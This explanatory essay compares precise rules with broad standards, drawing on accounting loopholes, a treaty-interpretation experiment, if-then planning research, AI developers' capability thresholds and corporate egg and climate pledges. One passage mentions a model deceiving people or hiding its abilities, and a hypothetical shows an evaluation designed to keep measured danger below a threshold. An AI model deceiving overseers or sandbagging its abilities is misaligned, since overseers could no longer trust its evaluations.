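The judges of the Inter-American Court had to decide how much to spell out in each order and how much to leave open until they saw what the government did. Anyone who drafts a law or a pledge faces the same choice, which lawyers call rules versus standards. Drafters decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while what a standard requires is decided afterwards. A ban on storing waste solvent within five metres of a drain is a rule. A duty to store solvent "safely" is a standard, since a court may decide only after a spill what "safely" required.

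### Who pays to work out the details

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares detailed rules with broad standards mainly by cost. A rule usually costs more to write, because someone has to find out in advance, for example, what distance from a drain is safe. A standard usually costs more to use, because every firm has to work out what it requires, and a court may have to work it out again.

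Suppose the solvent rule costs £200,000 to research and write, and the standard costs £20,000. Each time a firm stores solvent, it spends £100 looking up the rule or £1,000 on advice about the standard. The rule saves £900 per decision, so it repays its extra £180,000 after 200 decisions. If firms make 5,000 decisions, the rule costs £700,000 in total and the standard about £5 million. If they make only 50, the rule costs £205,000 and the standard £70,000.

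Frequent conduct therefore favours rules, but only if the cases are similar. If the 5,000 decisions involved 500 different chemicals, each needing its own research, writing the rules would cost £100 million and the standard would be far cheaper.

The cost of advice also affects conduct. A firm that won't pay £1,000 for advice has to guess what "safely" means, and may guess wrong. Kaplow therefore expects people's behaviour to conform more closely to rules than to standards.

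In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) distinguishes how detailed a law is from when someone supplies the detail. A rule can set one distance for all solvents or a different distance for each of a hundred, and a judge applying a standard can weigh twenty facts or one. The common complaint that rules forbid harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct is really about simple rules, and a more detailed rule might fix the problem.

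The comparison assumes that a court or regulator will eventually give the standard its content, which seldom happens with a corporate pledge.

### How companies build around a definition

People can also see where an exact rule's limits are. McBarnet's *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001), which draws partly on research with Christopher Whelan, describes how British companies in the 1980s used this knowledge to hide debts.

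A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' debts in its accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled who sat on B's board. To avoid both tests, A could set up B with two classes of shares, keep one class and give the other to its bank, so that each held exactly 50% and could appoint half the directors. But A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one, so A controlled B while B's borrowing stayed out of A's accounts. Accountants called B an "orphan subsidiary".

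Parliament replaced the definition in 1989. Under the new one, B counted as a subsidiary if A had a "participating interest" in it and actually exercised control. The legislators refused to define these terms further because they didn't want to help companies design another scheme. Companies responded with joint ventures owned 50-50 by two firms. Each firm claimed that it didn't control the venture, because the other could block it, and so didn't have to report the venture's debts.

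The same thing happened with national insurance, a British payroll tax. Employers in the financial sector avoided it by paying bonuses in shares. When the government extended the tax to payments in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange, employers switched to fine wine, which was not traded on such an exchange but which staff could also sell immediately.

Enforcing a definition strictly can make a loophole easier to defend. In 1981 the authorities successfully prosecuted company directors for including in their accounts a company they said they effectively controlled but had not yet fully acquired. The Department of Trade then stressed that companies had to follow the legal definitions exactly, so other directors could argue that the law required them to leave orphan subsidiaries out.

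Broad standards did not end such schemes. From 1991 a new body, the Financial Reporting Review Panel, could insist that accounts give "a true and fair view" even if they met every specific rule. By 2001 it had never used this power against creative compliance. It had only once used another broad power, which required companies to report the substance of their transactions, and that was against a small company. McBarnet suggests that regulators feared losing in court and setting a bad precedent, and that some thought the powers too blunt.

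Standards also tend to turn back into rules. Companies ask for guidance, and the examples in the guidance become new limits to work around. In one tax case, British judges disallowed a chain of transactions that had no business purpose and was "all over by lunch". Later schemes ran for longer, and their designers wrote a business purpose into the meeting minutes.

McBarnet's evidence comes largely from interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators. It explains well how companies evade exact rules, but it doesn't establish how often they do so, or how many companies reported a subsidiary only because the 1985 definition left them no excuse. Schemes like these also require expensive advice and a willingness to treat the law as an obstacle, so a small firm without a tax lawyer may obey the rules.

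Governments have also exploited narrow wording. Germany defended its 1915 chlorine attack by arguing that a ban on gas projectiles did not cover gas released from cylinders. The 1925 Geneva Protocol closed that loophole by banning the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" without specifying a delivery method.

### Evidence from accountants and auditors

Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, examined whether exact standards invite more manipulation than loose ones. They asked 253 auditors from one large firm about clients they believed had tried to manipulate their reported profits, and the auditors described 515 attempts.

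When a standard was precise, managers tended to design transactions around it. American companies at the time had to report a lease as a purchase if, for example, it lasted at least 75% of the asset's useful life, so a company could sign a lease for 74% and keep the debt off its balance sheet. When a standard was imprecise, managers tended to leave the transaction alone and choose a favourable interpretation, as a company might when estimating how many of its customers won't pay.

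Auditors were also less likely to demand a correction when the method suited the standard in this way. This implies that exact standards helped auditors stop managers who broke them without first designing a transaction. Under loose standards, auditors had more trouble stopping managers who picked a convenient estimate.

This was a survey rather than an experiment, and auditors could describe only the attempts they had noticed. A convenient estimate is probably easier to miss than an oddly designed lease, so the 515 cases can't establish which type of standard is manipulated more overall.

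An experiment can compare detailed rules and broad standards more directly by giving people the same facts but different standards. Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) did this with people who prepare company accounts and found that they reported less aggressively under the less precise standard. This supports the view that a precise limit can encourage people to go right up to it.

Audit committees, the part of a company's board that oversees its accounts, settle disputes between managers and auditors. In another experiment, *Audit Committee Support for Auditors*, committee members gave the auditor more support when the disputed item could be measured precisely. The experiment varied how measurable the item was, not how exactly the standard was worded, but the two often go together.

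These results are compatible because a precise standard can tempt managers to design around it and still put an auditor who catches a clear breach in a stronger position. Nelson's *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards* likewise describes a trade-off between how clear a standard is and how well it restrains aggressive reporting.

### Lawyers and a new satellite

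The accounting studies treat imprecision as one thing. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) argues that vagueness and generality have opposite effects when a new technology appears. A vague term supports both a strict and a lenient reading, so it divides readers. A general term includes anything recognisably of the same type, so most readers should agree that it covers the new technology. For example, a ban on vehicles would have covered the first motor car, but a ban on horse-drawn carriages would not. The difference matters in international law because states generally treat whatever a treaty does not prohibit as permitted.

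Canfil tested the argument on 450 people with legal training, whom he recruited mainly through the national security law societies of five American law schools between 2020 and 2025. About 41% had practised law, and nearly a third were not American. They took part in a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes, and the typical participant spent more than two hours on a legal brief of about 600 words.

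The briefs concerned an invented treaty in the year 2039. It allowed each country 1,000 "restricted" satellites and any number of "permitted" ones. One country had reached its limit and wanted to launch a new satellite called XNS, so it could do so legally only if XNS counted as permitted. Canfil randomly varied three things:

- **The satellite.** In one version, XNS differed only slightly from earlier satellites. In the other, it followed a path that never exactly repeated and that depended on the gravity of the Earth, Sun and Moon together.
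- **The treaty text.** The specific version referred to a satellite's "planetary barycenter", while the general version referred to its "gravitational centerpoint", a broader category that includes the first.
- **The client.** Some participants advised a neutral registration authority. Others advised the government that had invented XNS and regarded it as a top national priority.

Participants classified XNS as permitted or restricted and rated their confidence. Canfil combined the answers into a seven-point score from −3 (sure it was permitted) to 3 (sure it was restricted). The averages below follow from the regression results in Canfil's *Supplementary Material for Convergent Flexibility*.

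| Treaty text | Satellite | Average for neutral authority | Average for interested government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Ordinary | 2.06 | 2.08 |
| Specific | New kind | −2.04 | −2.30 |
| General | Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| General | New kind | 1.07 | 0.94 |

The specific text worked very well for the satellite its drafters had foreseen but failed for an unforeseen one. For the neutral authority, the average was 4.1 points lower for the unforeseen satellite, on a scale six points wide. Under the general text, readers leaned slightly towards restricting both satellites. This is strong evidence that exact wording can stop covering a technology after one unexpected change in its design.

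The client made little difference on average. Advisers to the interested government scored XNS 0.26 points lower than advisers to the neutral authority, a gap small enough to be due to chance. A computer analysis of the briefs found that, when recommending restriction, advisers to the authority stressed the plain meaning of the text, while advisers to the government warned more often that a lenient reading would damage the country's credibility.

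The largest gap between clients, 0.62 points, was for the general text and the ordinary satellite. This estimate is too uncertain to establish an effect, but it does not rule out a shift of up to about 1.3 points. The contest may also have understated the pressure on a real government lawyer. Participants only had to imagine a client, and they knew that the prizes depended on how clear, logical and persuasive their briefs were, and that the judges included a senior law professor.

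With the general text, advisers to the two clients gave similar answers on average, but individual readers disagreed widely. Their answers typically differed from the predicted average by about 2.2 points, compared with 1.9 for all participants, which implies about 1.4 for readers of the specific text. With a spread that wide and an average below 1, at least a sixth of those who read the general text must have classified XNS as permitted. Readers of the specific text agreed much more, although for the new satellite they agreed that the treaty did not apply.

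The experiment also can't separate generality from vagueness. The general text changed four provisions, using general terms in two and vague terms in the other two. Canfil mixed them deliberately, reasoning that if readers still leaned towards restriction, generality must have outweighed vagueness. The vague provisions may have caused the disagreement among readers, as the theory predicts, but testing that would require two more versions of the treaty, one only general and one only vague.

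### Tear gas and novichok

Canfil supports the theory with two real treaties. The Geneva Protocol is less than 350 words long and bans poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". In 1965 newspapers reported that American and South Vietnamese forces were using powerful new tear gases in combat. The United States had not ratified the Protocol but later wanted to join to influence negotiations on a new chemical weapons treaty. A government review in 1969 concluded that most opinion probably favoured applying the ban to tear gas. Only Australia, which also had troops in Vietnam, and Portugal, which was fighting a colonial war in Africa, openly supported the American view that the ban did not cover tear gas. President Ford renounced the use of tear gas in war in 1975, and the United States joined the Protocol.

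The general wording made the American position hard to defend. But Ford's order renounced only the first use of tear gas, as national policy, and kept exceptions such as rescuing downed aircrew. The United States therefore changed its conduct without formally accepting the other countries' interpretation. By then its troops had left Vietnam, so it gave up much less than it would have in 1969.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, by contrast, is about 200 pages long and lists chemicals by their molecular structure. The Soviet Union had secretly developed a family of nerve agents called novichok and kept them out of the negotiations, so they were not on the list. In 2018 attackers used novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. The Convention's members then spent more than two years updating the list.

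The states amending the Chemical Weapons Convention had to write an exact description of chemicals whose structure they did not fully know. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed to ban whole families of molecules, which would have covered at least 300 billion possible structures, many of them not very toxic. Russia proposed a far narrower description of the same families that would have covered seven. A compromise took effect in June 2020. Two months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was still not on the list.

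Canfil argues that the members could not find Russia in breach because the text omitted novichok, and that a general ban would have prevented this. But the Convention already contains a general ban. It defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical, unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose such as medicine or research. Using novichok to poison someone was therefore prohibited whether or not it was listed. The lists mainly determine which chemicals governments have to declare and open to inspection, so the omission made novichok harder to monitor. Russia denied responsibility, which it could have done under any wording.

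The case is still good evidence that exact lists become outdated and are slow to amend. The Convention is also a useful model for drafters because it uses a general prohibition to define what is forbidden and exact lists to specify what inspectors check.

### A capability threshold meets an unforeseen model

Suppose an AI developer worried about biological weapons is considering two promises. The first is a threshold, under which it will add safeguards before releasing any model that correctly answers at least 60% of a set of 500 questions about laboratory work. The second is a general duty to add safeguards before releasing any AI system that substantially helps a novice make a biological weapon. The developer's staff write both with chatbots in mind.

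Two years later the developer builds a model trained on genetic sequences. The model designs proteins but can't answer questions in English, so it scores 0% on the test. The developer can release it without safeguards and still comply with the threshold, even if nobody intended to evade it.

The general duty applies to the new model because "AI system" is a general term that plainly covers it. But "substantially" is a vague term, so the developer still has to decide whether the model's help is substantial. Suppose the developer runs a trial in which 14 of 100 novices complete a dangerous design task with the model and 8 of 100 complete it with ordinary software. The safety team could argue that the model raised the success rate by three-quarters, and the sales team could reply that 86 of the 100 novices who used the model still failed.

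The developer could combine a broad scope with an exact trigger by promising safeguards for any AI system, whatever its design, that raises novices' success rate by at least 5 percentage points. The protein model's 6-point increase would qualify. But with only 100 people in each group, the margin of error is nearly 9 points either way, so the developer would need a much larger trial to know whether the true increase is at least 5 points.

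The developer could also choose a task so hard that almost every novice fails with or without the model, which would keep the measured increase below 5 points without reducing the danger. This would be harder to do if an outside laboratory chose the task. Because such trials are expensive, the developer might keep the 500 questions as a routine check for the chatbots it releases every few months and use trials for systems the questions were not designed to test.

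## If-then plans and conditional safety commitments

A promise to add safeguards once a model reaches a threshold has the same form as an implementation intention, a plan to do Y when situation X arises. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer introduced the idea, and psychologists have tested such plans since the 1990s. In many of the experiments, researchers chose at random who would make a plan, which avoids the selection problem in research on treaties. But the researchers tested individuals with flu shot appointments and diets, not companies with products to release.

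### How an if-then plan works

A goal specifies a result, such as eating more vegetables. An implementation intention adds a situation and a response: "If the waiter asks what I want with my lunch, I will order salad." According to Gollwitzer and Brandstätter (1997), a goal alone often fails because people miss good opportunities when they are busy or upset, or react too slowly to ones that soon pass. Sometimes the situation also triggers a habit that works against the goal.

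*Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* describes two processes through which if-then plans should help. The planned situation comes to mind more easily, so the person notices it sooner. The plan also links the situation to the response in memory, so the person can act without much further thought. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) call this delegating control to the chosen opportunity. The diner decides at home what to order, and the waiter's question triggers the response.

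A plan can be precise and still lack the features that are supposed to make if-then plans work. According to *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (Melum and Martiny-Huenger, 2026), a true if-then plan needs a cue that the person can perceive, a response they can carry out directly, and a clear link between the two. "Going for a run on Thursday at 6pm" doesn't qualify, although it fixes the day and the hour. There may be nothing at 6pm to catch the runner's attention, and the runner may have to do other things first, such as finding shoes.

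### How large the effect is

In 2006 Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 independent tests of if-then plans in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* and found an average effect of d = 0.65. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If results follow a bell-shaped curve, an effect of 0.65 means the average person with a plan does better than about 74% of people without one. Most of the comparison groups had also set goals, so this was the benefit of adding a plan to a goal.

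Later evidence points to a smaller effect. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), in *The when and how of planning*, analysed 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on whether the outcome concerned thought, emotion or behaviour. The Behavioral Scientist's glossary entry *Implementation Intentions* gives the average as 0.36 overall and 0.27 for behaviour. It also reports two corrections for bias, which can arise when journals publish successful experiments more readily than failures. One lowered the overall average to 0.35 and the other to 0.15. With an effect of 0.15, the average person with a plan does better than only about 56% of people without one.

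The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure success. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* reports that Presseau and colleagues found effects of 0.19 to 0.77 on self-reported health behaviour, but only 0.14 to 0.37 on objectively measured behaviour. Small experiments can also inflate the average. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* found an overall effect of 0.31, which fell to 0.18 without the small studies that had unusually large effects. But the effect in children rose to 0.52 when the analysis left out studies with a high risk of bias, so weak research methods don't explain the whole effect.

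Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects when the plan had an if-then format, when people were highly motivated to reach the goal, and when they rehearsed the plan. The result for format is the closest to a finding about wording, but Melum and Martiny-Huenger question how Sheeran and colleagues identified if-then plans. They classified a plan as if-then only when its content was available, which favoured laboratory experiments where researchers supplied the plan and mostly excluded field experiments where people wrote their own. Some of the apparent advantage of the if-then format could therefore come from the laboratory setting.

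Melum and Martiny-Huenger's own analysis covers 12 comparisons with 2,399 adults who were trying to eat more fruit and vegetables. Those who made strict if-then plans reported eating 0.29 of a portion more per day than those who received encouragement without such plans. This is about 23 grams, at 80 grams a portion. All of the results are self-reported.

### Flu vaccinations and gym visits

One of the best tests outside the laboratory used official vaccination records. In *Using implementation intentions prompts to enhance influenza vaccination rates*, Milkman, Beshears and colleagues (2011) studied 3,272 employees of an American utility company who were over 50 or had a chronic illness. Every employee received a letter listing the times and places of free vaccination clinics at work. Some letters also had a space to write down a date, and others had space for a date and a time. Nobody collected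 what the employees wrote, so pressure to keep a promise to someone else can't explain the results.

Of the employees whose letter had no planning prompt, 33.1% got vaccinated at work. Milkman and colleagues estimated that the date prompt raised the rate by 1.5 percentage points and the date-and-time prompt by 4.2 points. Only the second increase was statistically significant. Comparing the two prompts gives weaker evidence than it seems to that a more exact plan works better.

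| Employees | Increase with date prompt (95% interval) | Increase with date-and-time prompt (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 1.5 points (−3.0 to 6.1) | 4.2 points (0.5 to 7.8) |
| Members of the company's main health plan | 5.3 points (0.3 to 10.3) | 6.0 points (2.0 to 10.1) |

Among members of the main health plan, for whom the researchers could adjust for medical history, the two prompts had almost the same effect. The researchers used the date prompt only at sites where the clinic ran for several days, because employees at the other sites had no date to choose. At sites with several clinic days, the date-and-time prompt raised vaccination by a statistically insignificant 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, compared with 7.9 to 9.5 points at sites with a single clinic day. Much of the date-and-time prompt's advantage in the full sample may therefore come from the one-day clinics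 rather than the extra detail in the plan.

Milkman and colleagues hadn't predicted this difference between sites, and the employees at those sites may have differed in other ways. Still, the difference fits the theory, because someone who forgets to go on Monday can go on Tuesday unless the clinic is open only on Monday.

Workplace records would also slightly overstate how many extra people got vaccinated. Among health plan members, the date-and-time prompt raised vaccination at work by 6.0 points but vaccination anywhere by only 5.5. The half-point difference came from people who would otherwise have gone to a doctor or pharmacy.

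Voting also takes place on a single day, but planning had only a small effect in a trial that The Behavioral Scientist describes. Before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary, researchers randomly chose some of 287,228 registered Democrats to receive a phone call asking when they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout was 43.8% in this group and 42.9% among people who received no call. Many of the voters never answered, and the estimated effect on those the callers reached was 4.1 percentage points. But this estimate includes any benefit of being reminded to vote.

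Planning appears to do even less for actions that people repeat. In another experiment, 877 members of a private gym in the American Midwest completed a survey for $20. Half of them chose the days and hours when they would exercise over the next two weeks and could receive calendar invitations. The others recorded when they had exercised over the previous two weeks. The planners then averaged 2.3 gym visits, compared with 2.6 for the others. The result was precise enough to rule out an increase of more than 2%.

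The planners took the task seriously. They were more than twice as likely to visit on a day they had planned as on any other day. The plans predicted when people would exercise but did not make them exercise more.

### From a person to a company

An if-then plan helps people who already want to do something but forget or put it off. In an English experiment on cervical screening, 92% of the women who planned how to make an appointment attended, compared with 69% of those who did not, but both groups were already highly motivated. An AI developer is unlikely to forget that its new model may be dangerous, since its staff will have spent weeks testing it. If it fails to add safeguards, the more likely reason is that some of its managers would rather release the model on time, and a plan can't give them a motive to wait.

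A person's if-then plan also works partly by cutting out deliberation. The diner orders the salad before thinking about chips. A company has no single memory in which a test result could trigger a response, and several committees may discuss the result before anyone acts, which gives them plenty of time to change their minds. Some deliberation is useful, because a faulty test shouldn't automatically halt a project, but it removes a mechanism that helps explain why these plans work for individuals.

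By Melum and Martiny-Huenger's criteria, many conditional safety commitments have the words "if" and "then" but neither a perceivable cue nor a directly actionable response. A diner readily notices a waiter's question, but to find out whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, staff have to design tests, run them and argue about what the scores mean. Staff also can't directly carry out a commitment to "appropriate safeguards", because the developer still has to decide what those are and build them.

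Psychologists claim that if-then plans can help groups as well as individuals. Keller, Bieleke and Gollwitzer (2019) also discuss research on using them to curb escalation of commitment, in which people persist with a failing course of action because they have already invested in it. A developer that has spent heavily on training a model will face a similar temptation. But a few people working on a shared task are quite unlike a company whose safety and sales teams want different things, and none of these experiments randomly assigned companies to make conditional promises.

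Some parts of the technique could help a company even without the psychological effect. The company can schedule tests for fixed points in training, name one person who must respond to the results, and rehearse the response. Most importantly, it can prepare the response in advance. Suppose a developer needs 12 weeks to build a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and its test results arrive three weeks before the planned release. If it starts building the filter only then, keeping its promise will delay the release by nine weeks. If the filter is ready, keeping the promise will cause almost no delay. Preparation helps by making the promise easier to keep, not by strengthening a link in anyone's memory, so it should also influence managers who care mostly about the release date.

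A developer that releases a model every few months faces the same decision repeatedly, more like a gym member than an employee with one chance to get vaccinated. Its established routines may matter more than what it wrote down. The exception is a release it can't undo, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that anyone can use to run the model), because there is no second chance to act, as with the one-day clinic.

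### What developers did at their thresholds

Anthropic had promised stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model fell short of this threshold, its policy required it to act as though the model had crossed it.

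That happened in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold but could no longer rule that out, as it had for earlier models. It released the model with ASL-3 protections, including automated filters for conversations about such weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. Critics objected that Anthropic had narrowed the security requirements shortly beforehand, but the release complied with the policy as it then stood.

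The case shows the value of preparing a response in advance and wording the trigger to cover uncertainty. A promise that applied only to proven danger would have let Anthropic wait for better evidence before acting. It is harder to tell whether the promise changed Anthropic's conduct, since a company worried enough to write such a policy might have built the filters anyway.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework had two levels. A model that reached "High" capability needed adequate safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" capability also needed them during development. For biology, High meant that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. In July 2025 OpenAI applied this level to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and added monitoring and other protections against misuse. The company said it was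 acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the system met the definition.

The wording of OpenAI's framework caused a dispute in February 2026, when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High for cyberattacks, again as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California's Senate Bill 53. The group argued that a High rating for cyberattacks required safeguards against malicious users and also against the model itself acting against its developer's wishes, for example by deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without the second kind.

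OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those extra safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, so on its reading the model did not meet the condition. It explained this interpretation in the safety report that accompanied the model.

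The two sides disagreed about whether the promise had one condition or two. OpenAI's reading may well be what the drafters intended, since a duty to guard against a model acting on its own makes more sense for a model that can work alone for long periods. But OpenAI, which would have had to add the safeguards under the other reading, chose between the two itself and published its choice with the model. It could have prevented the argument by adding a clarifying sentence to the framework beforehand.

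An exact statement of both conditions wouldn't have settled whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no definitive test for that, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. The dispute would have been about the evidence instead of the wording, and only OpenAI could see much of that evidence.

Six months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, but did not formally designate the model as Critical until 1 September. Two days later, it began releasing Astra to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

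OpenAI had applied the High rating to GPT-5.3-Codex without definitive evidence. With Astra, 25 days passed between OpenAI's first public statement of doubt and the Critical rating. The delay doesn't prove a breach, because OpenAI did act during those days. But "we cannot rule it out" can work as a trigger in one case and as an early warning in another, unless the text specifies which it is. The release also depended on OpenAI's own judgement that its safeguards were adequate. Outsiders had no test for whether the restrictions were enough that was comparable to checking the exact date of the designation.

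## Corporate pledges with deadlines

A date is about the easiest part of a promise for outsiders to check. Since the 2000s, companies have made dated promises about hens, greenhouse gases and forests, and many of the deadlines have now passed. Most of these promises are about equally precise, yet companies kept some far better than others, so wording can't fully explain the difference.

### Cage-free eggs

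More than a thousand food companies have promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens, many of them by the end of 2025. A typical pledge specifies the product, the share (100%) and the date, so anyone with the company's purchase records could tell whether it had kept the pledge. Outsiders rarely have those records, so the campaign groups that do most of the checking rely heavily on what companies tell them.

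The largest count comes from the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of 84 animal protection organisations. By July 2025 companies had fulfilled 92% of the cage-free egg pledges due in 2024 or earlier, up from 89% in the previous report, according to Sarfas's *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (2025). The count covered 1,147 companies, according to Ethical Marketing News' *New Report*, so about 90 had not kept their pledges. The share that finished on time may be lower than 92%, because a company with a 2020 deadline that finished in 2024 presumably counts as a success.

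The 92% also leaves out the large group of pledges due at the end of 2025. The Open Wing Alliance (2023) had already counted almost 2,500 pledges, so probably more than half of all pledges fell due after 2024. BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (May 2026) described a widening gap in American food service between companies that were fulfilling their pledges and those that were not, but it still gave the fulfilment rate for the earlier deadlines.

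Several companies changed their promises before the 2025 deadline. Radisson Hotels promised in 2019 to go cage-free worldwide by 2025, reported little progress and then removed the deadline, according to Wicked Leeks' *Cracking progress on cage-free eggs while others fall fowl of commitments*. Because the Alliance counts pledges with public deadlines, a company that deletes its date could drop out of the statistics instead of being counted as a failure, unless the Alliance records the original date.

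In Britain, 25 companies had met their cage-free egg pledges or were making progress in 2024, and 15 were at risk of missing the 2025 deadline, according to Compassion in World Farming's *EggTrack 2024 highlights cage-free progress in Europe* (2024). The supermarkets Asda, Lidl and Morrisons were among those at risk, and Spar was not reporting its progress. Ethical Marketing News' *2025 Cage-Free Egg Commitment Deadline Looms* says Iceland had dropped its pledge, but Which?'s *Retailers are still stocking eggs from caged hens* lists it as having a later target date. In either case, Iceland no longer had a 2025 deadline.

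The measured share of pledges kept can depend heavily on how companies that don't report are counted. EggTrack, Compassion in World Farming's tracker, followed 219 companies in 2021. Only 156 of them (71%) reported any progress, as did only 26 of the 47 with global pledges (55%), according to FMCG Magazine's *The demise of the cage is inevitable*. If, for example, 140 of the 156 went on to meet their deadlines, the success rate among companies that reported would be 90%. Among all 219, it would be 64% if every company that didn't report failed and 93% if every one succeeded.

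A commenter on the forum post *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* points out that counting companies instead of eggs can also mislead. If nine small restaurant chains buy a million eggs each and keep their pledges, while a supermarket buys 91 million and breaks its own, 90% of the companies have succeeded but only 9% of the eggs are cage-free.

Even "100% cage-free" leaves some room for interpretation. The pledge by the British discount chain Heron Foods covers only eggs sold in their shells, not those in a ready-made cake. Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs shops in airports and stations, announced in 2026 that it had reached 100% worldwide. In Asia, though, only 62% of its eggs were physically cage-free, and it also used credits, which pay farmers for producing cage-free eggs that go to other buyers. The Alliance accepted this as fulfilling the pledge and praised the company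 for disclosing it.

Some pledges required no change from the companies. Marks & Spencer has used only cage-free eggs since 2002, Waitrose since 2008, Sainsbury's since 2009 and the Co-op since 2010, so all four would already meet a pledge to be cage-free by 2025.

The share of hens that are cage-free provides a check on companies' progress that doesn't depend on company reports. In the United States, 48% of laying hens were cage-free by May 2026, up from 10% a decade earlier. The pledges probably contributed to this by assuring farmers that they would have customers. But eleven states have also passed laws against producing or selling eggs from caged hens, and a supermarket in a state that bans their sale has to stop selling them whatever it pledged. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* treats such laws as a rival explanation for companies' progress, along with the European Union's ban on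 the barest type of cage from 2012.

Bird flu makes the American figures even harder to interpret. It has killed tens of millions of hens since 2022 and pushed egg prices to record levels. If 48 hens in a flock of 100 are cage-free and an outbreak kills ten of the caged hens, the cage-free share rises to 53% without any farmer removing a cage. If it kills ten cage-free hens instead, the share falls to 42%. Shortages could also affect the pledges directly. A company that can't find enough cage-free eggs may buy whatever is available, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that blames a shortage really faced one.

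### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

Climate targets have a number and a date too. In 2017 the airline Finnair said it would cut its carbon emissions relative to its activity by about 17% between 2013 and 2020. In 2020 its financial statements didn't mention that target but contained two new ones, to halve emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

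Finnair was fairly typical of a large group of companies that Lu, Kim and Jiang describe in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a research summary published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2025. They examined 1,041 companies with targets for 2020, using data mostly from CDP, a non-profit to which companies report environmental information. Of these companies, 633 reported meeting their target and 88 reported missing it. The other 320 had stopped reporting on the target or moved it to a later year.

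For 117 of the silent companies, which had promised to cut their total emissions, the researchers could work out the result from the companies' emissions data. They found that 63% would have missed their targets. The success rate therefore depends heavily on how one treats the 320:

| Treatment of the 320 silent companies | Targets met | Companies counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 633 | 721 | 88% |
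| Assume they all failed | 633 | 1,041 | 61% |
| Assume 63% of them failed | 751 | 1,041 | 72% |
| Assume they all succeeded | 953 | 1,041 | 92% |

The 72% is only a rough guess, because it applies the result for 117 companies to 203 others, some of which had intensity targets like Finnair's. But companies that failed were clearly more likely to stay silent. Among companies that reported an outcome, 12% had failed, and the failure rate was about five times as high among the silent companies that the researchers could check. Leaving out the silent companies therefore makes the targets look better kept than they were.

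It is also uncertain how much the targets changed what companies did. The pandemic grounded aircraft and closed factories in 2020, so some companies probably met their targets for total emissions because they had less business. Others may have set targets they were already going to reach. The research doesn't estimate what companies would have emitted without targets.

Companies that missed their targets seldom drew attention to the failure. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 that had failed. Only 26 of the reports acknowledged the failure, and only 16 did so in plain words such as "missing" the target. None of the 88 companies issued a press release about it. Journalists covered just three of the failures, all of which the companies had already admitted. The researchers found no coverage of the targets that had disappeared.

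Missing a target also had no significant effect on a company's share price, trading volume, shareholder proposals or environmental ratings. But announcing a new target brought favourable press coverage and better ratings. A company could therefore benefit from announcing an exact target and face little penalty for missing it.

FedEx and Kraft Heinz were exceptions. After news headlines reported that they had missed their targets, their share prices fell relative to the market and shareholders submitted environmental proposals, according to Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets*. Two cases can't show that the missed targets caused the falls, but other companies could easily conclude that it is safer to keep quiet.

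These results are a problem for the theory that exact promises are better kept because breaking them damages a party's reputation. The targets were exact enough for three academics to establish that companies had missed them. But missing a target can embarrass a company only if someone checks and publishes the result, and almost nobody did.

Targets have become more common since then. Jones (2026) reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, and considers many of those targets to be at risk. New rules in the European Union and California were meant to make companies report their emissions regularly, and the European rules also cover progress on targets. If the rules work, fewer targets should disappear without explanation, and the recorded failure rate may rise even if companies perform no worse.

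### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

Companies made vaguer promises about forests. In 2010 the Consumer Goods Forum, an association of large retailers and manufacturers, resolved to help achieve zero net deforestation by 2020. The New York Declaration on Forests, which governments, companies and campaigners endorsed in 2014, supported the goal of ending, also by 2020, deforestation for farm products such as soy, beef and palm oil. Farmers were still clearing forest for all three after 2020, so neither goal was met.

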